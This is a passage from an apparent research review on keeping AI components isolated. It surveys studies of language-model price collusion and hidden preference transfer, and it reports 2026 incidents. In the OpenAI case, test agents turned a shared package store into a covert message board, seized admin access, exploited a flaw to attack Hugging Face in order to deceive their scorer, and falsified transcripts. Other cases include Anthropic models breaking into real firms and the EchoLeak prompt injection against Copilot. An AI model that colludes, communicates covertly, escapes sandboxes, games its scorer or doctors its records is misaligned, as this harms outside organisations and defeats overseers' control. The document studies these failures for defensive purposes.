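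Language models reach high prices much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or say that the competitor was a machine. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both produced prices above the competitive level. The prompt that emphasized profit raised the firms' profits close to monopoly level. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which mentioned selling more by undercutting.

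Only 221 of the more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans warned against a price war, and a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its actions. To test whether such a warning could affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change, which shows that the notes affected its pricing.

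In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the more collusive prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Average profits were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The finding therefore held after two years of progress in language models, but the more capable model did not collude more successfully than GPT-4 had.

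Results also vary between models of the same generation. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) set up markets of four firms using the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. Lee then measured the share of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly that the firms captured. Markets run entirely by Claude captured 79%, those run by Gemini 72%, and those run by DeepSeek 24%. The GPT markets captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

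Bichler and colleagues found that the way a developer deploys a model can matter as much as the model. Agents that set a price every period after reading a full history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing plan at intervals moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the rival's prices.

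An isolated agent's counterpart to a price is an output that other components need for their work. There is no reason for boundary software to block such outputs, and each can be harmless by itself. The pricing studies are therefore direct evidence on Drexler's question of whether separate systems will act together against the interests of the people around them. They are weaker evidence about leaks, because no firm passed on confidential information. On leaks, Dineen, Ren and colleagues found in *Despite Instructions* (2026) that some frontier models, but not others, learned through repeated interaction to convey a value the researchers had told them to withhold.

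### Which remedies researchers have tested

The work on learned communication suggests training components separately. Foerster and colleagues tested this only in part, by comparing agents that shared parameters with agents that had their own. Separate parameters made a code harder to learn, but three agents still learned one in the switch task. The agents shared a reward in every version, and the researchers did not try removing it while keeping the channel. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms had separate rewards from the start and still arrived at high prices. Separate objectives are therefore not enough to prevent coordination when the environment makes it profitable for each party.

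Researchers have more thoroughly tested giving the teacher and student different base models. This usually weakens subliminal learning through numbers, as the Pythia results show, but does not reliably weaken it when students learn from probabilities. Some models are also much better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one. In one set of tests, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A developer who tested transfer in only one direction would therefore learn little about the other.

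In markets, mixing models does not reliably prevent coordination. Lee found no significant overall difference between single-model and mixed markets. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made markets more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, and adding Claude made them less so. Only the market with one firm running each company's model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested other differences between agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The figures measure how far prices rose above the competitive level.

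| Competing agents | Rise in price |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both told to value long-run profit | 22% |
| One told to value long-run profit, one short-run | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

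Differences in aims, information and learning method all reduced coordination, but a difference in model size hardly did. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Designers of dual-model agents often suggest making the quarantined model smaller, but this result gives no reason to expect that size alone would stop the two models from coordinating.

The effect of adding agents was also inconsistent. Keppo and colleagues measured a rise of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The drop after three fits Drexler's view that collusion is harder when more systems must take part. But the four Claude firms in Lee's study captured most of the monopoly gain, so having four agents doesn't reliably prevent collusion.

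Clearing a component's history should prevent it from learning what another component's behaviour means. When Dineen and colleagues tested this, clearing the receiver's history removed nearly all of the effect, while clearing only the sender's removed part of it. On this evidence, the receiver is the better choice for a developer who can clear only one side. Clearing history can also make an agent worse at legitimate work. In a test by Fish and colleagues with a single seller, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them between periods.

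Restricting shared feedback also helps. Dineen and colleagues found that withholding further feedback stopped the improvement but did not undo what the models had already learned, so a developer would need to restrict feedback from the start. In Keppo and colleagues' market, giving one agent less information about the other's past prices cut the price rise by about two thirds. An agent that plans once, as CaMeL does, already limits this kind of feedback.

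Instructions are a less dependable remedy. Fish and colleagues told both firms to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken the threat of a price war, but prices hardly changed. Yet two short-sighted agents in Keppo and colleagues' market priced competitively, so the effect seems to depend on how the prompt expresses the aim. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a prompt forbidding collusion with a mechanism that enforced the rule from outside the models, and that only the mechanism reduced collusion. This agrees with the security tests, in which controls outside the model held up better than instructions to the model.

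These experiments tested the remedies in games, markets and training runs. They do not show how much each remedy would protect an agent such as CaMeL or FIDES, or how many legitimate tasks it would prevent the agent from completing.

### How laboratory incentives affect the results

Several features of the experiments make coordination easier than it would be in most working agents. The early communication tasks rewarded the agents for little besides coordinating. Pricing agents faced the same competitors for hundreds of rounds and got quick feedback on what each price had earned. A quarantined model that starts afresh for every question, and gets no feedback on what the planner did with its answer, has much less to learn from.

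Researchers also choose conditions in which an effect is likely to appear. Feng and colleagues report results for each type of student at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, and exclude students whose writing had become incoherent. This is a sensible way to test whether transfer is possible, but it does not show how often an ordinary training run would produce it. Most teachers in these studies also had a strong, simple preference, and the students trained on little besides the teacher's output.

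But the incentive to coordinate can also arise naturally. Two agents working for different clients may both do better at a shared task if one discloses something its client wants kept private. Dineen and colleagues also mention a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, assigned to separate tasks, used shared infrastructure to exchange messages without authorisation.

Other design choices could make the laboratory studies underestimate coordination. Lee used the cheapest models with minimal reasoning, and most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million parameters. Nobody in the pricing studies was trying to make the agents collude, whereas an attacker could look for the models, prompts and feedback that work best. Tests for one known trait can miss others. A company may also run the same pair of components millions of times, so even a rare form of coordination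 could occur often enough to matter.

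## What has been observed in running systems

The public record of how isolation fails in running systems consists of incident reports, audits of commercial services, and flaws that researchers found in products. In some cases, nobody had built a boundary, or a mistake had left it open. In others, the boundary existed, but both sides shared a resource that could carry information between them. In one case, at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, agents got through by exploiting a flaw in the software that enforced the boundary. That case also involved a shared resource, and it is by far the largest on record.

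### OpenAI's cybersecurity tests

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack software. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular known vulnerability to retrieve secret text from a program. Each agent works in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and OpenAI switches off some of its usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access. The agents were also supposed to have no contact with each other, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what went wrong.

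OpenAI ran a package store inside its own network so that agents could install software. Agents in separate sandboxes used the same store, many of them with the same credentials. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file its task required, and it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The store, which OpenAI had meant only for packages, had become a covert channel for messages. OpenAI reports that the agents built this first message board with the credentials it had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability.

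OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator access to it.

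OpenAI then replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It also removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. The incident response leads did not yet realise how much the agents' communication mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The new store was still shared, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages in it, using only the permissions for installing packages.

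Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

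The agents could not have attacked another company through the store alone, so they exploited a previously unknown flaw in its software to reach the internet. They then gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and some private data by using login details that other people had accidentally exposed online and exploiting weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

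### Why the agents cooperated

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of its tasks, the specified vulnerability cannot be used to reach the secret. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the discussion.

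Agents with impossible tasks could pass only by cheating, and a general way to cheat would help all of them. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret text without solving the task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it, so hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Many recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task and joined anyway.

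OpenAI scored each agent on its own task, but some agents risked failing theirs to get information for the others. As in the pricing experiments, separate objectives did not prevent coordination. Training is a likely reason. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool, and found afterwards that models had sometimes improvised channels during training when the tool was switched off. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

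When OpenAI wiped the store in July, it cleared the agents' shared memory but not whatever the research model had learned in its weights. The model had trained during the weeks when the first board was in use, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a board more obvious to its agents.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They traced a random sample of messages to their writers and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 of them. Some agents had also communicated outside the main board.

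The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators found no sign that the analysis agents had lied but could not rule it out. The main counts are more reliable than the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did, because the investigators could check the counts against the stored messages.

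OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigation did not cover the events of May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of the company's safeguards. Most of what is known about the early warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed

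OpenAI removed the package store from this research environment and shut down the research model. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes share.

To improve detection, OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. It says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it tested the monitor on a case whose outcome it already knew. An alert would not have been enough by itself, since the one in June led to a decision to let the test continue. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

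OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models, to discourage cheating and unauthorised communication. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%. These measures would reduce the number of attempts to cross a boundary, but they would not strengthen the boundary.

### How far the case counts against isolation

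These agents were never isolated by Goguen and Meseguer's definition, since one agent's actions could affect what another saw. The package store was not designed to keep its users apart, and agents could see which packages others were installing even before any of them left a message. The system did not meet the conditions of the proofs described earlier, so the incident does not contradict them.

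OpenAI's agents looked for notes from other agents in a shared package store and wrote replies, and in May they did not need to break anything to do so. This is evidence against assuming that separate sandboxes guarantee separate agents. A shared package store is a reasonable convenience for ordinary software, because an installer does not look for notes or reply to them. The store had looked safe because of the old assumption that an isolated program has no aims. That assumption failed once the programs were persistent agents with tasks they could not complete.

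The agents also had no information-flow control. Each one read the others' messages in the same context it used for planning, and many treated them as assignments. A system like FIDES would have labelled the messages untrusted and could have blocked consequential actions based on them, which might have slowed recruitment to the attack. It would probably not have stopped the agent that wrote the first note, because no planted text had misled that agent. Labels would also have been hard to enforce inside these sandboxes, because agents wrote and ran their own code instead of choosing from a fixed set of tools. The checks would have had to cover the sandbox's connections to the outside.

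Nearly all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were present. The agents were copies of two models, they faced the same obstacle, and they could watch and answer each other for days. The case fits his account of when collusion occurs, but it weakens his claim that designers control the conditions, because OpenAI wrongly believed it had prevented contact between the agents.

The case also gives some support to Schroeder de Witt's premise that similar models share expectations. Agents often understood terse messages immediately, without the context a stranger would have needed. Two agents independently set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents understood each other so easily because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. But the store could carry whole files, so the agents never had to choose which few bits were most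 worth sending. The case therefore does not test the strategic confinement argument, which is about that choice.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will look for any remaining holes. This is a strong argument against relying on complex software to contain agents that are good at finding software flaws, but a weaker one against removing a connection altogether. If OpenAI had given each agent its own fixed copy of the packages, the agents could have installed software without sharing a place to write. However, OpenAI would have had to decide in advance which packages the agents needed, and they might still have found a flaw in the sandbox itself.

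### Caches shared between customers

A shared resource can leak information even if no component is trying to send any. Companies that sell access to language models often cache the intermediate results of processing a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the model can reuse those results and respond sooner. When customers share a cache, an unusually fast response may reveal that another customer recently sent a prompt that began the same way.

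Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent random prompts from accounts they controlled and compared response times for prompts that could have been cached with times for prompts that could not. They required very strong statistical evidence to conclude that a provider was caching prompts, and they found it at eight. At seven of those eight, unrelated customers shared a cache. After they reported this privately, at least five providers made changes. The audit showed that customers could affect each other's response times, but not that anyone had used this to spy on another customer.

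By November 2026, commercial providers were limiting each cache to one organisation, workspace or account, according to *Where the Savings Go* (2026). Customers can still end up sharing a cache if they go through a relay, a service that forwards requests to many model providers. A relay checks each customer's identity but often forwards everyone's requests with the same credentials, so the provider treats them as a single customer. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 28 model listings on OpenRouter, a large relay, and found that different accounts shared a cache on 12 of them. They also examined five open-source programs for running a relay. None gave each customer separate credentials by default, and all five let customers share a cache when the credentials were shared.

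The cause resembles boundary laundering between agents because each service does its job correctly, but information about where a request came from is lost between them. Separate credentials may not be enough to fix it. Anthropic, for example, allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces, so a relay with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. Sun and colleagues propose labelling every use of the cache with the original customer. This would raise costs by an estimated 1.7% to 2.5% if customers still share the public text that comes before their private requests.

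Better-behaved models would not change these leaks, because the cache works the same way however the model behaves. An agent that reads untrusted text and has access to such a cache could also use it deliberately, but none of these audits tested that.

### Private data and outside mail in one context

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could obtain confidential information by sending an employee an email. If Copilot later read that email while answering a question, instructions in it could make Copilot put private data into its answer in a form that the employee's software would send out without the employee clicking on anything.

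*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this as a failure of Copilot's isolation. Microsoft's protections included restrictions on outgoing links and a filter meant to recognise injected instructions, and the researchers got past each of them. Nothing separated the stranger's email from the company's documents once both were in the model's context. The flaw combined the three ingredients named in *Sandlock*: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world.

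The model only had to follow text that it read, which required no aim of its own and no unusual ability. Among other remedies, Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey anything between them, but that would still depend on the model following this instruction. In a dual-model design, the model that read the email would have no access to the company's other documents, so it could not reveal them whatever the email made it do.

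Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the researchers published it, and customers did not have to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers. The case shows that a widely used product was open to such an attack, but not that criminals had carried one out.

### Tests with an open internet connection

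After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of the same kind.

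The models reached the internet without having to defeat any boundary, and each worked alone. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The models' behaviour still mattered once they were outside. One stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another recognised a real company and continued. A third, Claude Mythos 5, kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and acted recklessly. Meta has also disclosed that a testing error gave one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company.

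In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing the agents to connect to outside services. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the test by acting against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents reused accounts and material it had left there. As at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes came into contact through a service they could all reach, although nobody had tried to prevent this in AISI's case.

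### Sorting the failures

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the 2026 incidents as one phenomenon. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected theirs to the internet, and AISI did so deliberately. The OpenAI case has to be divided further, because the agents made contact through a shared resource but reached the internet through a software flaw.

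| Case | Kind of failure | What crossing required of the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Boundary absent | Following text it read | Keep outside mail and private data in separate contexts |
| Anthropic's and Meta's tests | Boundary absent by mistake | Using an open connection | Check the connection before and during each run |
| AISI's test | Boundary absent by choice | Using an open connection | Allow only the connections the test needs |
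| Prompt caches and relays | Shared resource | Nothing | Separate the caches, and keep each customer's identity attached |
| Contact between OpenAI's agents | Shared resource | Noticing that others used the store, and leaving messages | Remove the store or give each agent its own |
| OpenAI's agents reaching the internet | Software flaw | Finding and exploiting an unknown vulnerability | Fewer connections, and independent layers of protection |

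Only the last case required the model to defeat a working control. More capable models will probably make such cases more common, unless developers first use those models to find and repair the flaws. In the other cases, a developer could have removed the opening without knowing how capable the model was. Capability still affected the damage, since a weaker model with an open connection might not have been able to break into anything.

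Martin says the incidents shared a lack of monitoring. That fits Anthropic's tests, where nobody noticed the open connection for months, and AISI has acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch its test as it ran. It fits OpenAI less well, because staff there saw the message board in May and again in June but did not treat it as a reason to stop.

### How often isolation held

None of these reports has enough data to calculate how often isolation works. That would require the number of runs with a boundary in place, the number in which a component tried to cross it, and the number in which it succeeded, but incident reports mostly cover successful crossings.

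A few reports give a total number of runs, but these totals can't be used to work out how often a closed boundary holds. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access, and found that models had broken into real systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500. This rate measures serious misbehaviour when the boundary may have been open. AISI's figure of ten runs in 122 also describes behaviour with an open connection. Its sandboxes kept the agents away from its own systems every time, but no agent tried to break through, so this is little evidence that the sandboxes were strong.

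OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues examined only agents that had interacted with the board, so nobody has reported how many of the others looked for a way out and failed, or how many never looked.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. In the 2026 incidents, the companies and AISI had told capable models to attack computer systems and had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. An assistant that sorts invoices has much less reason to explore its surroundings. None of the incidents involved an agent built like CaMeL or FIDES, so they neither confirm nor refute the benchmark results for those designs.

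Some failures probably go unnoticed. The two organisations Anthropic could reach before its first report had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents, which it found only after identifying more transcripts from runs with internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, fixed in August 2025, that could have leaked private data directly from OpenAI's servers. A company monitoring its own computers might have seen no trace of it.

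Small leaks would be the hardest to find. Investigators could reconstruct what OpenAI's agents did because the agents wrote tens of thousands of messages, many in recognisable English, and the messages were stored. A component that revealed one fact by failing a task or choosing a particular category would leave a record that looked like ordinary work.
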